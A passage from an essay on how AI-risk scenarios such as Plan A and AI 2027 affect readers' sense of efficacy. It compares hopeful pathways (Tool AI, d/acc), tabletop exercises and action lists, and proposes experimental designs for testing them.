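On LessWrong, one reader responded to Plan A by quoting Frodo's wish in *The Lord of the Rings* that none of this had happened in his time. Another was sick of such despair and wrote that "we are in a golden age of purpose". The first, whose sadness was easy to mistake for fatalism, replied that he had no plans to give up and only wished for quieter times. Neither said that Plan A had changed what he would do.

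Alexander regained some hope as the plan took shape, but he had helped to write it. Tyler John, another early commenter, was already working on the technology for verifying a deal. Kokotajlo's team published proposals for domestic regulation and a one-page summary, and he then testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Testifying gave him a chance to influence legislators, but he may have been invited more because of *AI 2027*, since the vice president had read his work long before Plan A existed.

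Plan A seems to have one advantage over the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which is that even people who hear only a brief summary of it will hear the remedy. Many second-hand accounts of *AI 2027* left the slowdown ending out. Mowshowitz expected that most people who discussed Plan A wouldn't read it and would reduce it to a few points, beginning with slowing AI down and making a deal with China.

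### Other ways to show a course of action

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has described two hopeful pathways, Tool AI and d/acc. In the Tool AI pathway, people build powerful systems for particular purposes and refrain from building general ones that act on their own. This could raise response efficacy by showing that society might get many of AI's benefits without superintelligence, whereas Plan A only postpones it. It does less for self-efficacy, because most of the restraint would have to come from developers and regulators, and someone would have to stop companies that preferred to race.

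The name d/acc comes from defensive acceleration, Buterin's idea of speeding up technologies that protect people, such as secure software and better defences against pandemics. This pathway does the most for readers' self-efficacy, because a programmer can make one piece of software harder to hack, and a school can install air filters, without waiting for a president to act. Some of these measures protect the people who take them even if nobody else does. Buterin considers them worth having whether or not superintelligence is near. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks they wouldn't be enough against a superintelligence, so a reader could feel capable of doing something that didn't solve the problem.

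The Foresight pathways resemble the hopeful article in Roniger's experiment, which raised support for federal regulation but was less effective than the frightening one at building support for a six-month pause. A hopeful pathway may likewise build more support for some policies than for others, though a short article is only indirect evidence of how a full scenario would affect readers.

In a tabletop exercise, the participants make the choices themselves. The AI Futures Project runs one, and invites people to request a session or run their own. A player acting as president may propose a treaty, see China refuse it, and then find that a better offer works. Seeing an action change the outcome could raise her sense of response efficacy more than reading a scenario would. Playing alongside others who cooperate might also raise collective efficacy. Players don't keep their roles' powers after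 the game, so a gain in self-efficacy would be most realistic for officials, who may one day face similar decisions. A game that ends in catastrophe despite everyone's efforts could leave all the players more fatalistic.

The small LessWrong experiment on imagining oneself as president is weak evidence that such role-play doesn't have to make cooperation seem hopeless, but its participants had no opponents. A better trial would assign some people to play and others to read an account of the same game, so that only the experience of choosing differed. It would need many separate games, because everyone in a game shares its result. With ten players in each game and a correlation of 0.2 between their answers, 200 players would provide only about as much information as 71 people tested separately.

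The simplest design ends with a list of things to do. *AI 2027* had such a list, though on its About page rather than in the story. It recommended a course on AI governance, two policy fellowships and a research training programme called MATS. This helps with self-efficacy for a student choosing a career, who can apply immediately, but most of the scenario's million visitors weren't going to change careers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks for things nearly anyone can do, such as contacting a representative, but a reader may doubt that one letter matters.

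Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that a list of actions should devote more words to why an action works than to how easy it is. For writing to a representative about AI, the list would cover which bill the representative will vote on, how close the vote is likely to be, and what the bill would change.

In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after Plan A, Larsen (2026) called for more scenarios of every kind and invited people to write competing ones, especially for plans that might be as good as his. He observed that nobody had publicly worked through other well-known proposals in nearly as much depth. A competing scenario could start with a voter or an engineer in 2026 and show how the president came to want the deal.
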